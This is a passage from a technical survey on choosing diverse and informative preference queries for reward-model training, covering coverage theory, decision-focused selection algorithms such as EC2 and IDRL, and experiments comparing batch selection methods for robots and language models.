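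*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes coverage of every candidate policy, meaning that no candidate often takes an action that the starting policy rarely takes. This assumption is hard to meet even with very diverse data. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, notes that when data is collected uniformly, the amount needed can depend on the number of possible states, which may be enormous.

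Newer results require less coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a shift from conditions on all policies to conditions on a single policy. Zhu and colleagues prove such a result for preference data. The loss in reward depends on the width of one vector, the average features of the best responses minus a fixed reference vector. If that vector lies along the first feature, ten questions on the first feature give the better bound.

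This result requires a pessimistic policy, which scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Without pessimism, covering the best responses isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses where picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of labels n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Without pessimism, the batch must also cover the bad responses well enough to avoid overestimating their rewards, which is an argument for diversity.

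Another argument is that nobody knows the best responses in advance. If we did, we would hardly need the reward model.

When every response has its own separate reward, coverage depends on which responses the comparisons connect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify this connectivity and the margin between the rewards as the two factors that determine how many comparisons a learner needs. For example, comparing A with B five times and C with D five times doesn't show whether A is better than C. With λ = 1, the width for the difference between the rewards of A and C is 1.04. Comparing A with B three times, B with C four times and C with D three times also uses ten labels, but reduces that width to 0.65.

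### Features the model lacks

All these widths are valid only if the model has the right features. Suppose that people care about a robot's speed and noise, but the model's features describe only speed and distance. Two behaviours that differ only in noise have ψ = 0, so their width is zero. A width of zero implies complete certainty that people value the two equally, even if everyone prefers the quieter one. No batch can cover noise, because none of the model's features represents it.

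A missing feature can also corrupt the weights of the features that are present. Suppose people value each unit of speed at +1 and each unit of noise at −2, and each extra unit of speed in the pool adds one unit of noise. A model without a noise feature learns a weight of −1 for speed, which predicts preferences correctly within the pool. With a quieter motor, it would still prefer the slower behaviour even when people preferred the faster one, no matter how small its width for speed. Adding questions in which speed and noise vary separately would expose the problem as inconsistent answers, but the model couldn't fix it without a noise feature.

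In such cases the choice of questions determines which wrong reward the model learns. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the available model whose predicted choices are closest to people's on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. For example, people may like speed only up to a point, while the model gives speed a single weight, positive if faster is better and negative if slower is better. Questions about slow cars teach it a positive weight, and questions about fast cars teach it a negative one. An even mixture can teach it a weight of zero, which doesn't help predict people's choices in either group. Here a diverse batch shows that the model is too simple but doesn't make it more accurate.

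### Features that change during training

A neural reward model can learn features it lacked at the start, but V can go out of date as the representation changes. Suppose we choose five questions on each of two features, and training then changes the representation so that all ten questions have ψ = (1, 0). The widths become 0.30 and 1.00, just as if we had chosen a concentrated batch. We could detect this by recomputing V after each round of training, but only after people have answered the questions.

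The linear theory fits better when developers freeze the network and train only the final layer, which *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* describes as widespread practice. Freezing the network keeps the widths valid, but training then can't add any feature the network lacks.

### When the policy moves away from the pool

Developers use the reward model to train a policy, which then produces responses unlike those in the pool. Even in the linear model, width grows in proportion to the length of ψ. Five questions on each feature give a width of 0.41 for responses that differ by 1 in one feature, but 4.1 for responses that differ by 10. Training also favours responses with high estimated rewards, including those whose rewards the model overestimates.

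*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the starting policy may not solve this. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the model that best fits the starting policy's responses generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would lead to the model that best fits those responses. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the reward model was accurate near the starting policy, and the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away.

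One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. This adds no new comparisons, so it can't cover a direction missing from the original batch. In a summarisation experiment that used a larger reward model in place of people, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

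Most of that gain may come from another change Ackermann and colleagues made, to the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. In a separate test with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. They also weakened the reweighting so much that a pair a billion times more likely under the current policy would count at most about 2% more. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much the shift in responses hurts performance. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses sped up training and improved results on an evaluation set.

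Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses can turn the shift into an advantage. Kim and colleagues define a coverage factor C as the largest ratio, in any direction, of the feature variation among the target policy's responses to that among the current policy's. If the current policy's responses vary 100 times less than the target's in some direction, C is at least 100.

One proof shows that a learner who labels only the starting policy's responses may need on the order of C/ε² labels to reduce the error in the weights to ε. A learner who labels a new batch from each updated policy needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), ignoring constants and some logarithms. With C = 100, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 900 labels. Each batch must be large enough to move the policy closer to the target, which improves the next batch's coverage. The result applies to direct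 preference optimisation with fixed features, not to a separate reward model whose features change.

Diversity still matters in their theory. When half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from their design over prompts and replies, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on C.

### Accuracy outside the training data

Recent experiments vary the sources of training data more often than width. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained reward models on two preference datasets, Skywork and Tulu, separately and together. Its benchmark mostly measures how often a model picks the one correct response out of four. For every starting model, the combined data gave a better average score than either dataset alone. Skywork helped more with safety and staying on topic, and Tulu helped more with factual accuracy. The combined dataset is also larger, so the comparison doesn't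 isolate the effect of diversity.

The same study used some of the reward models to train a policy, Tulu 8B SFT, on prompts from the Tulu data. Before this training, the policy's average score across nine tasks was 54.1.

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 60.4 |
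| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 |

The first row excludes models that the researchers deliberately trained badly. Adding Skywork to the Tulu data raised the benchmark score by at least 7.9 points but made no clear difference to the policy. Using Skywork alone, without the policy's training prompts, lowered the policy's score by roughly 1 to 4 points. This fits the example in which only one feature matters, because broader data improved average accuracy but the policy needed coverage of its own prompts. The last row shows that the match between the reward model and the policy can matter even more than the choice of data.

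In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) measured the effect of adding sources more directly, although they predicted whether an AI agent would succeed at a task, not which response people prefer. They trained a predictor on attempts by one or two language models and tested it on attempts by a model absent from training. Its probability of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one averaged 0.795 when trained on one model's attempts and 0.835 when trained on two models' attempts. Adding a second model also added more attempts, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Adding more benchmarks to the training data did not improve predictions on unseen benchmarks.

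A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data can matter more than its accuracy on familiar data. *RewardDance* (2025) compared image reward models of different sizes on 2,500 pairs held out from their training data and over 4,000 pairs from other datasets. Accuracy on the other datasets better predicted how well the trained image generator followed its prompts. The study varied model size, not data diversity, so it supports measuring coverage outside the training set but doesn't show how to improve that coverage.

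Studies that train the policy directly on preferences suggest caution about variety for its own sake. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on prompts like those in the test worked better than training on synthetic prompts from a different distribution. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) tried to make responses more diverse by asking the model for different answers or sampling more randomly. Both methods lowered response quality, and the paper suggests that the added diversity fell in regions of low reward. Comparisons between poor responses can still teach a reward model what to avoid, but they may give little coverage of the differences between good ones.

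## Learning the reward compared with learning which behaviour is best

Liu and colleagues describe active learning with human feedback as choosing comparisons that make the estimated reward model more accurate. But people usually want a reward model in order to choose good behaviour, and many values of w lead to the same choice. If a passenger prefers the motorway whenever the exchange rate between speed and smoothness is above 0.3, then once the rate is known to be above 0.3, measuring it to two decimal places won't change which road the car should take.

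In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) tested 3,000 random weight vectors in a driving simulator. The error in the weights varied smoothly, but the error in the resulting path took only a few distinct values. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that collects food and has time for only four moves. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

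### Two questions that are worth more together

Asking only which action is best can take fewer questions, but those questions can lose the property of diminishing returns. Suppose two independent weights, w₁ and w₂, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A robot must choose between a safe action with reward 0 and a bold action with reward w₁ + w₂ − 1. The bold action is better only if both weights are positive, which has a 25% chance, so the robot starts with 0.811 bits of uncertainty about which action is best.

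The robot asks an error-free question about the first feature. If that feature's weight is negative, the safe action is best and no uncertainty remains. If it is positive, the two actions are equally likely to be best, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. The average uncertainty falls from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so the question is worth 0.311 bits. A question about the second feature is also worth 0.311 bits alone, but it is worth 0.5 after the first question. Together they provide 0.811 bits, more than the 0.623-bit sum of their separate values.

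The two answers are independent given w, but not given the best action. For example, if the safe action is best and the first weight is positive, the second weight must be negative. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) describes the same problem in medicine, where test results can be independent given the patient's condition but not given the best treatment.

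With only these two questions in the pool, greedy selection would choose both. We can add a third question that compares the bold and safe actions directly. People answer it correctly only 86% of the time because the bold action is hard to imagine.

| Batch | Bits about w | Bits about the best action | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature question | 1 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Direct question | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.04 |
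| Direct question and one feature question | 1.21 | 0.519 | 0.18 |
| Both feature questions | 2 | 0.811 | 0.25 |

Greedy selection for information about the best action picks the direct question first and then a feature question. This gets 64% of the best possible value, whereas submodularity would guarantee at least 75% for two questions. Greedy selection for information about w does better in this example, even though it doesn't take the decision into account, because it picks both feature questions and so always finds the best action.

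Expected reward has the same problem. After a positive answer about the first feature, the bold action has an expected reward of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, no better than the safe one. Each feature question therefore adds nothing alone, although the pair adds 0.25. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the expected rise in the highest predicted reward after one comparison, for learners with Gaussian beliefs about the reward. Choosing questions this way often beat existing methods in the paper's benchmarks, but scoring questions one at a time can't identify two that are useful together when neither has value alone.

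### How much greedy selection can lose

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, prove that such losses can grow almost in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Their construction resembles the annotator who may have read the answer scale backwards. Suppose one of 1,024 behaviours is best, each behaviour has a ten-digit binary label, and the pool holds three kinds of question:

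- A control question reveals whether the annotator reads the scale backwards.
- Ten digit questions each ask for one digit of the best behaviour's label, but a backwards reading reverses the answer.
- For each behaviour, a checking question reveals whether that behaviour is best, however the annotator reads the scale.

The control question and the ten digit questions identify the best behaviour in 11 steps. But none of them, if asked first, changes the probability that any given behaviour is best. A greedy learner that chooses each question for its information about the best behaviour therefore checks behaviours one at a time, which takes about 512 questions on average. With n hypotheses (here 2,048, one for each combination of behaviour and scale reading), the greedy learner needs at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many questions, or about 47 times as many here.

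The proof covers every greedy rule that scores a question only by how its answer would change the probabilities of the possible decisions. This includes rules that minimise the chance of a wrong decision.

Choosing questions without considering the decision can be just as bad. Suppose a person has one of 1,000 equally likely preferences, each question checks for one of them, and only one preference would change what the robot should do. Asking about that preference settles the decision in a single question. Generalised binary search rates all 1,000 questions equally, so it needs about 500 on average.

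### Cutting edges between decisions

Golovin and colleagues' algorithm, EC2, avoids both failures by rewarding progress towards the decision even when the probabilities of the decisions have not yet changed.

1. List the hypotheses and group them into classes that share the same best decision.
2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, with a weight equal to the product of their prior probabilities.
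3. When an answer rules out a hypothesis, cut every edge attached to it.
4. Always ask the question with the largest expected weight of newly cut edges, and stop when none remain.

In the bold-action example, edges connect (1, 1) to each of the other three candidates. A negative answer about the first feature rules out (1, 1) and cuts all three edges, while a positive answer cuts two, so the question cuts 2.5 edges on average. The question about the second feature would also cut 2.5 on average if asked first, but after the first question it cuts one edge or none. Diminishing returns again hold after every possible answer, so the objective is adaptive submodular.

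With the 1,024 behaviours, the control question rules out half of the hypotheses in every class. That cuts 75% of the edges, although every behaviour remains as likely as before. Checking one behaviour cuts only about 0.3% of them on average. EC2 therefore asks the control and digit questions and finishes in 11 steps.

Golovin and colleagues prove that EC2 needs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions on average as the best policy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For the 2,048 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is about 16. Their proof relies on the uncorrected version of Golovin and Krause's theorem. The bound by Esfandiari and colleagues, which is also logarithmic, still applies to EC2 and allows up to 259 questions in this example.

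EC2 requires a finite list of hypotheses, with the prior probability and best decision for each. The time to choose a query is proportional to the number of queries times the number of hypotheses, so choosing from a pool of 500,000 queries with 1,000 sampled weight vectors takes about 500 million steps. A complete grid of weights is feasible only with few features, because ten values per weight give 10,000 hypotheses for four features and 10¹⁵ for fifteen.

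Noisy answers are harder to handle. Golovin and colleagues make a separate copy of each hypothesis for every possible pattern of errors and put all its copies in the same class. Each hypothesis needs N copies if exactly one of N answers is wrong, but 2^N if every answer can be wrong independently. In the second case the rarest copy has a tiny probability, which weakens the guarantee. With 100 questions and a 10% error rate, the guarantee allows more than 460 times as many questions as the best policy needs. Simply asking all 100 questions never takes more than 100 times as many, so the guarantee is of no use in this case.

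### Decisions from noisy answers

Multiplying each edge's weight by the probability of the answer under each of its two hypotheses avoids the copies, but Chen and colleagues show that it can favour questions with random answers. In their example, three candidates have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and the first two lead to the same decision. A question with a random answer removes 0.18 of edge weight, while an error-free question that identifies the first candidate removes only 0.112. Volume removal can also favour questions with random answers.

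Their algorithm, ECED, reduces a hypothesis's weight only if the answer is not the one it makes most likely, then subtracts a correction that gives random questions a score of zero. The number of questions it needs is at most a constant times

(k/c) · (log(kn/δ) · log(n/δ))²,

where n is the number of hypotheses, δ is the permitted chance of a wrong decision, and k is the most questions that the best policy ever needs to reach a somewhat lower error rate. The noise term c is the smallest (1 − 2ε)² in the pool, where ε is a question's error rate. If the worst question has a 27% error rate, the noise raises the bound by a factor of about five. The logarithms matter much more: with 1,000 hypotheses, k = 10 and δ = 5%, they contribute a factor of about 14,600.

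The proof also assumes that a question's error rate doesn't depend on the hypothesis, which is false under the Bradley-Terry model. ECED still made fewer errors than every other method tested, including information gain about the target, in simulations of preference learning with 20 possible targets.

Greedy information gain also does better in practice than its worst case suggests. Golovin and colleagues used choices between lotteries to identify which of four economic theories best described a simulated person. Information gain beat random questions, but generalised binary search and minimising the expected loss from a wrong decision did worse than random. A fast approximation to EC2 beat information gain when the theories' parameters were known, but did slightly worse when the parameters were uncertain.

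### Comparing behaviours that could be best

Robotics researchers have built similar ideas into preference queries. Wilde and colleagues look for two weight vectors that are both plausible but recommend very different behaviour. The regret r(w, w′) measures how much worse the best path for w is than the best path for w′ when w′ is true. Their method chooses the pair with the largest

P(w) · P(w′) · [r(w, w′) + r(w′, w)],

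and asks the person to compare the two best paths. These paths differ a lot in reward, so the comparison is usually easy. In the driving simulator, simulated people had an average probability of 94% of answering correctly, compared with 84% for questions chosen by mutual information.

After ten questions in the simulator with four features, choosing questions by mutual information gave more accurate weights than choosing them by regret, but the two methods led to equally good driving. The regret method did better with more features. For a mobile robot with 19 weights, it found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the mutual information method still had an average error of about 15% after eight.

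The method requires a planner that can find the best path for any weights. With a language model, that could mean training a separate policy for every candidate reward. Comparing only the best behaviours also excludes potentially useful questions, and in the bold-action example it leaves only the unreliable direct question.

Lindner and colleagues allow any question, including ratings of short clips. Their method, IDRL, finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then selects the question that provides the most information about that difference. Such questions can also complement each other. In the bold-action example, each feature question alone provides 0.5 bits about the difference in reward, and the two together provide 1.5 bits.

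In one set of tests, simulated robots had to stop at a certain point in a corridor. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot fell 2.4 units of reward short of the best policy when IDRL chose the questions, compared with 11.8 when they were chosen at random and 13.3 when they were chosen for information about the reward. The reward learned with IDRL was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL took about 40 hours to run on this task, while the simpler methods took two or three. With neural networks and 1,400 simulated comparisons, IDRL did better on average across standard robotics tasks but worse than random questions on a few.

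### Choosing what counts as the same reward

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer decide which differences between rewards matter by choosing a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two rewards are. For example, f can measure how closely they agree on which of two trajectories is better. The method asks the question that maximises the expected value of f for two rewards drawn independently from the posterior after the answer. More questions have no value once any two plausible rewards agree on everything f measures. Estimating this expected value requires only samples from the current posterior, plus a planner if f requires one.

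They prove a 63% guarantee that holds if the expected agreement is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, but they don't show that any of their three choices of f meets this condition. An obvious choice, setting f to 1 if two rewards have the same best behaviour and 0 otherwise, fails it. In the bold-action example, the expected agreement starts at 62.5%, rises to 75% after one feature question and reaches 100% after both, so the second question adds twice as much as the first. This score depends only on how likely each behaviour is to be best, so Golovin and colleagues' lower bound applies to it too.

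The experiments used simulated people and tested rewards in a different setting from the one in which they were learned. In one, the researchers learned a reward for feeding a patient from questions about one model of robot arm and tested it on another model. In another, they learned a reward for writing quality from comparisons of comments on a Reddit forum about pets and tested it on a philosophy forum. The method's rewards predicted preferences in the new setting better than those learned with mutual information. But f could use examples from the new setting and mutual information could not, so the results may partly reflect the benefit of knowing where the reward will be used.

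### Choosing a batch for the final language model

Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, avoid this question by designing the batch to improve the final policy directly. They study direct preference optimisation and measure a policy by its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

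A design D gives each pair of responses a share of the labelling budget. With n labels, once n is large enough, the trained policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

(C/n) · tr(I Σ_D⁻¹),

with high probability, where C is a constant and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a linear model, Σ_D is the average of ψψᵀ over the design, up to a constant factor, and the inverse covers only directions that comparisons can measure. The matrix I describes how much the best policy's responses to the same prompt vary in each direction. An error in w therefore matters only in so far as it would change how the policy chooses between responses.

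The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n because small errors around the best policy have only a second-order effect, so halving the error in w quarters the loss. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same trace, averaged over a prior, that holds for any way of training a policy on the chosen comparisons, so no training method can make up for a poor design by more than a constant factor.

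The trade-off is the same as for the robot that made 90% of its choices on one feature. If the matrix I is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, the best design asks 75% of its questions about the first feature. An even split, which D-optimal design would choose for equally informative questions, needs 25% more labels to reach the same bound.

Like the V-optimal criterion, this trace is not submodular in general, but Han and colleagues don't need submodularity to choose shares. Both matrices depend on the unknown best policy, so in practice Han and colleagues compute both from the starting model instead, and they prove that this works well if the best policy is close enough to the starting model. They also assume that the model can represent the best policy exactly, and that each prompt has at least two candidate responses that differ in any direction that matters.

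In a simulation with 12 features, the design's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Mukherjee and colleagues' D-optimal method. A test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data used the design to select 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 comparisons for training a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this model's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses more often than did those of a model trained on arbitrarily chosen comparisons. A smaller experiment with film reviews also favoured the design. Neither language-model experiment compared the design with another design method, so only the simulation suggests that targeting the policy is better than targeting the reward.

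### Why learn the whole reward

Learning more than the current decision requires is useful because the decision may change. In the bold-action example with only the feature questions, a learner can stop as soon as it finds a negative weight, so it needs 1.5 questions on average instead of 2. Suppose it stops because the first weight is negative, and a design change then raises the bold action's reward to w₁ + w₂ + 1. The best action now depends on the second weight, which the learner never asked about. If the person is still available, the learner can ask then, and the average returns to 2 questions, the same as asking both at the start, but if the person is unavailable, the learner has to guess.

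Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, because it aims for a good policy in a single environment. Wilde and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. In the driving simulator, the quality of a learned path had a correlation of 0.92 with the quality of paths in new traffic situations, compared with 0.28 for the accuracy of the weights. But weights that were almost exactly right worked in every situation. For the mobile robot, whose features described particular areas of a building, neither measure predicted performance on new routes.

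*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer directly, using expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. A learned reward can be used to plan in a new environment, while a copied policy is tied to the one where the expert acted. However, demonstrations in one environment generally reveal only part of the reward. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations wherever the learner would gain the most information. After n rounds, the worst loss across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

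If each environment tested a single direction and its information didn't depend on w, their selection rule would be greedy D-optimal design. Preparing for many tasks can therefore amount to learning the whole reward, and it can also restore diminishing returns. For example, suppose the robot in the bold-action example must also perform two other tasks that each depend on the sign of one weight. The best behaviours for the three tasks together then identify w, so information about them is the same as information about w, and the 63% guarantee for greedy batches applies again.

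## Experiments that compare diverse, uncertain and random batches

If we know the features, the noise and the purpose of the reward model, we can use theory to rank two batches, but we need experiments to find out whether queries in real pools overlap enough for the ranking to matter. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment must keep the pool, the batch size and the measure of informativeness the same and change only how the method handles overlap. Robot simulations come close to this, but most language-model experiments compare random selection with a rule that scores each query separately.

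### Six ways to choose ten robot queries

Biyik and colleagues compared six batch methods on five simulated tasks: driving a car, reaching with a robot arm, throwing an object into a basket, landing a spacecraft and swimming. The rewards had three to six features. For each task, they generated a pool of 500,000 queries from random actions and simulated 100 people who had random reward weights and never made mistakes. Each method selected 60 queries in batches of ten, or 90 on the harder landing task.

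All six methods chose from the same shortlist, the 200 queries with the highest individual mutual information. Earlier sections covered five of them: top-k selection, medoid selection, boundary medoid selection, successive elimination and the greedy DPP method. Medoid selection takes the most central query in each cluster instead of the cluster's average, because the average may not match any pair of trajectories. The sixth method, simulated annealing, searches for the batch with the highest joint mutual information by making random changes to a trial batch. It sometimes accepts a worse batch to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

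A small example shows how some of these methods differ. Suppose two weights are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the shortlist contains six queries, with ψ = (4, 0), (3.5, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 2.5) and (0, 2). Each method picks two queries.

| Method | Queries chosen | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | (4, 0) and (3.5, 0) | 0.95 bits |
| Medoid selection | (3.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) | 1.42 bits |
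| Successive elimination | (4, 0) and (0, 3) | 1.59 bits |
| DPP method | (4, 0) and (0, 3) | 1.59 bits |

Top-k selection picks two queries about the same weight. Medoid selection covers both weights but doesn't use the scores within each cluster, so it picks the middle query instead of the best one. Successive elimination keeps the best query on each weight. The DPP method picks the same pair if σ is set by Biyik and colleagues' rule, which gives σ = 0.52 for two queries and two features.

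To measure learning, Biyik and colleagues tracked the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, then compared the areas under the learning curves. The DPP method beat all five alternatives on four tasks, with p below 0.005. Successive elimination did best on the landing task, and it beat top-k selection and both medoid methods on every task. Top-k selection came last overall. Even plain medoid selection beat it on four tasks and roughly matched it on the landing task.

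The comparison between medoid and top-k selection is the clearest evidence that diversity itself helps. Both methods choose from the same shortlist, but medoid selection picks queries that are spread out, even if their individual scores are lower. It still led to faster learning on four of the five tasks.

The DPP result is also more convincing because Biyik and colleagues used the same value of γ and the same rule for σ on every task. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) criticises diversity heuristics because they often need tuning on each dataset, which isn't feasible when a project collects its labels only once. The 2019 version of the DPP method had this weakness, since it used a different γ for each task.

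However, the p-values don't measure the size of the advantage. Each test compared two methods on the same 100 sets of weights, so a small but consistent difference would produce a low p-value. Error-free answers also favour diverse batches, because repeating a question is less wasteful when answers are noisy. The advantage would therefore probably be smaller with real people, especially on close comparisons.

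### What the other baselines can show

Simulated annealing was the only method that tried to maximise joint mutual information directly, and the DPP method beat it on four tasks. But Biyik and colleagues stopped the annealing once it had run as long as the slowest of their own methods, and they acknowledge that a longer search could have done better. The result therefore shows that the determinant leads to a good batch quickly, but not that it is a better objective than joint mutual information.

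The six methods didn't include sequential greedy selection for joint mutual information, which has the 63% guarantee and would have been a stronger competitor.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret with these simulated people. The learner assumed that people make mistakes, but the simulated people never did, so it overestimated the value of repeating a question. A method that perfectly maximised the learner's joint mutual information might therefore repeat close comparisons when it shouldn't. The DPP kernel penalises near-copies whatever the noise level, so the DPP method could perform better because the noise model is wrong. A fair test of the two objectives needs simulated people who make mistakes at the rate the learner expects.

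The comparison with asking one question at a time has a different problem, because that method searched a continuous space of trajectories instead of the pool. The search failed to find good queries on the landing and throwing tasks, where the DPP method learned more per question even though it chose ten questions before seeing any of their answers. Biyik and colleagues expect asking one at a time would do better if both methods used the same pool.

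Batches have a clear advantage when computing time is limited. In four minutes, the one-at-a-time method can generate six or seven driving questions and the DPP method about 80. Biyik and colleagues found that the DPP method learned much more in the first four minutes than either the one-at-a-time method or random selection.

Random selection drew from all 500,000 queries, whereas the DPP method used the 200 most informative. The gap between them therefore reflects the benefits of both informative and diverse queries. Biyik and colleagues blame redundant queries for the poor results of random selection, but a random batch of trajectories can also contain many queries that are uninformative on their own.

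Their study with ten people can't separate these effects either, because it had no comparison method. It used successive elimination with volume removal instead of the DPP method. The learned weights reflected recognisable differences between people. Two of the ten had unusual views on collisions, and one of them would rather hit the other car than leave the road. In the throwing task, people differed in which basket they preferred and in whether missing both was better than hitting the wrong one. About 100 answers were enough to learn reasonable throws, but random or top-k selection might have done just as well.

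### Unusual comparisons for a language model

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) ran the largest of the language-model tests that include diversity. They trained reward models on responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. Each selection method then chose 125 to 1,000 pairs, which an existing reward model labelled.

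The new reward model was a small neural network on top of fixed embeddings. Shen and colleagues checked how well it ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts. They also used it to pick the best of the 500 responses to each prompt, and the labelling model then scored the chosen response.

The competing methods represent different ideas of a good batch:

- Entropy sampling takes the pairs whose winner is hardest to predict.
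- Maximum difference takes the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward.
- One design method maximises the determinant of the sum of ψψᵀ, which encourages variety but ignores how predictable the answers are.
- A coreset method looks for a small sample that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.
- BatchBALD estimates the batch's joint mutual information.

Shen and colleagues' two D-optimal methods include the factor p(1 − p) in the determinant, so they favour comparisons that are both varied and hard to predict. The second also counts information from earlier rounds. Across models, datasets and batch sizes, both did better on ranking and on picking the best response than the other methods, including those that selected for unpredictability alone or variety alone. Their results also varied less across the five random seeds.

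Despite their name, these methods don't build a D-optimal batch. Finding one among 20,000 pairs is too hard, so Shen and colleagues approximate the determinant around the point where the batch contains the entire pool. They then take the pairs with the largest slopes. For the determinant, the slope is proportional to

p(1 − p) · ψᵀM⁻¹ψ,

where M is the information matrix of all the pairs in the pool. This is top-k selection with a different score. Two identical pairs have identical scores, so the method will happily choose both.

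Suppose the pool has 900 questions about speed and 100 about smoothness, and each question is equally informative about its own feature. The score is 1/900 for every speed question and 1/100 for every smoothness question. A batch of 100 would therefore contain all the smoothness questions and none about speed, so its determinant would be zero. Sequential greedy selection would choose 50 of each.

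The version that counts earlier labels corrects this slowly. After one batch, the score of a new smoothness question falls to 1/200, because M now includes 100 earlier answers about smoothness as well as the 100 new questions. If every new pool has the same mix, speed questions reach the same score as smoothness questions only after eight batches of 100. The version without earlier labels never selects speed questions.

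Real response pairs differ in many features, so a batch of 125 or more would rarely be this one-sided. But the experiment supports selecting pairs that are unusual for the pool and hard to predict. It doesn't test whether accounting for overlap within a batch improves the result further.

The D-optimal methods learned more from the same number of labels when batches were smaller, while the other methods showed no clear trend. This is consistent with larger batches wasting labels on similar pairs, since smaller batches limit how many similar pairs a method can select before the next update. But smaller batches also let Shen and colleagues retrain the network more often, which improves the features used to compute the score, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

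BatchBALD's weaker results could reflect poor estimates more than a flaw in its objective, which accounts for overlap. The number of posterior samples limits how high those estimates can go, and a batch of 125 informative comparisons could reach that limit long before it is full. After that, BatchBALD would have little basis for choosing the remaining comparisons.

When Shen and colleagues expanded the pool to allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, learning became more efficient in most cases for every method, and entropy sampling gained the most. A reward model can label such pairs easily because it scores every response. A person may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a good apology, so the gain may not carry over to human labels.

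Zhao and Jun also tested D-optimal selection on Anthropic's data with fixed features and found that it did well early but then improved slowly. The advantage in Shen and colleagues' tests may therefore depend on the number of labels as well as the method.

### Better pairs from the same prompts

Two other studies improve the choice of responses for each prompt and leave the variety across prompts to chance. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a small model, Pythia-70M, as both the language model and the reward model. They approximated the posterior over the roughly 512 weights in the reward model's final layer as a Gaussian. For each prompt, the method draws a random reward function from this posterior, takes the response that scores highest under it, and then chooses a second response to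 compare with the first.

A setting α controls how the method chooses a rival response. At α = 0, it picks the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain, and at α = 1 it favours strong rivals. The baseline compares two random responses. PairRM, an existing reward model, labelled the comparisons, and Cercola and colleagues updated their model after every 200.

| How the pair is chosen | Accuracy after 1,400 comparisons (three runs) | Accuracy after 3,500 comparisons (one run) |
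|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Most uncertain rival (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong rival (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

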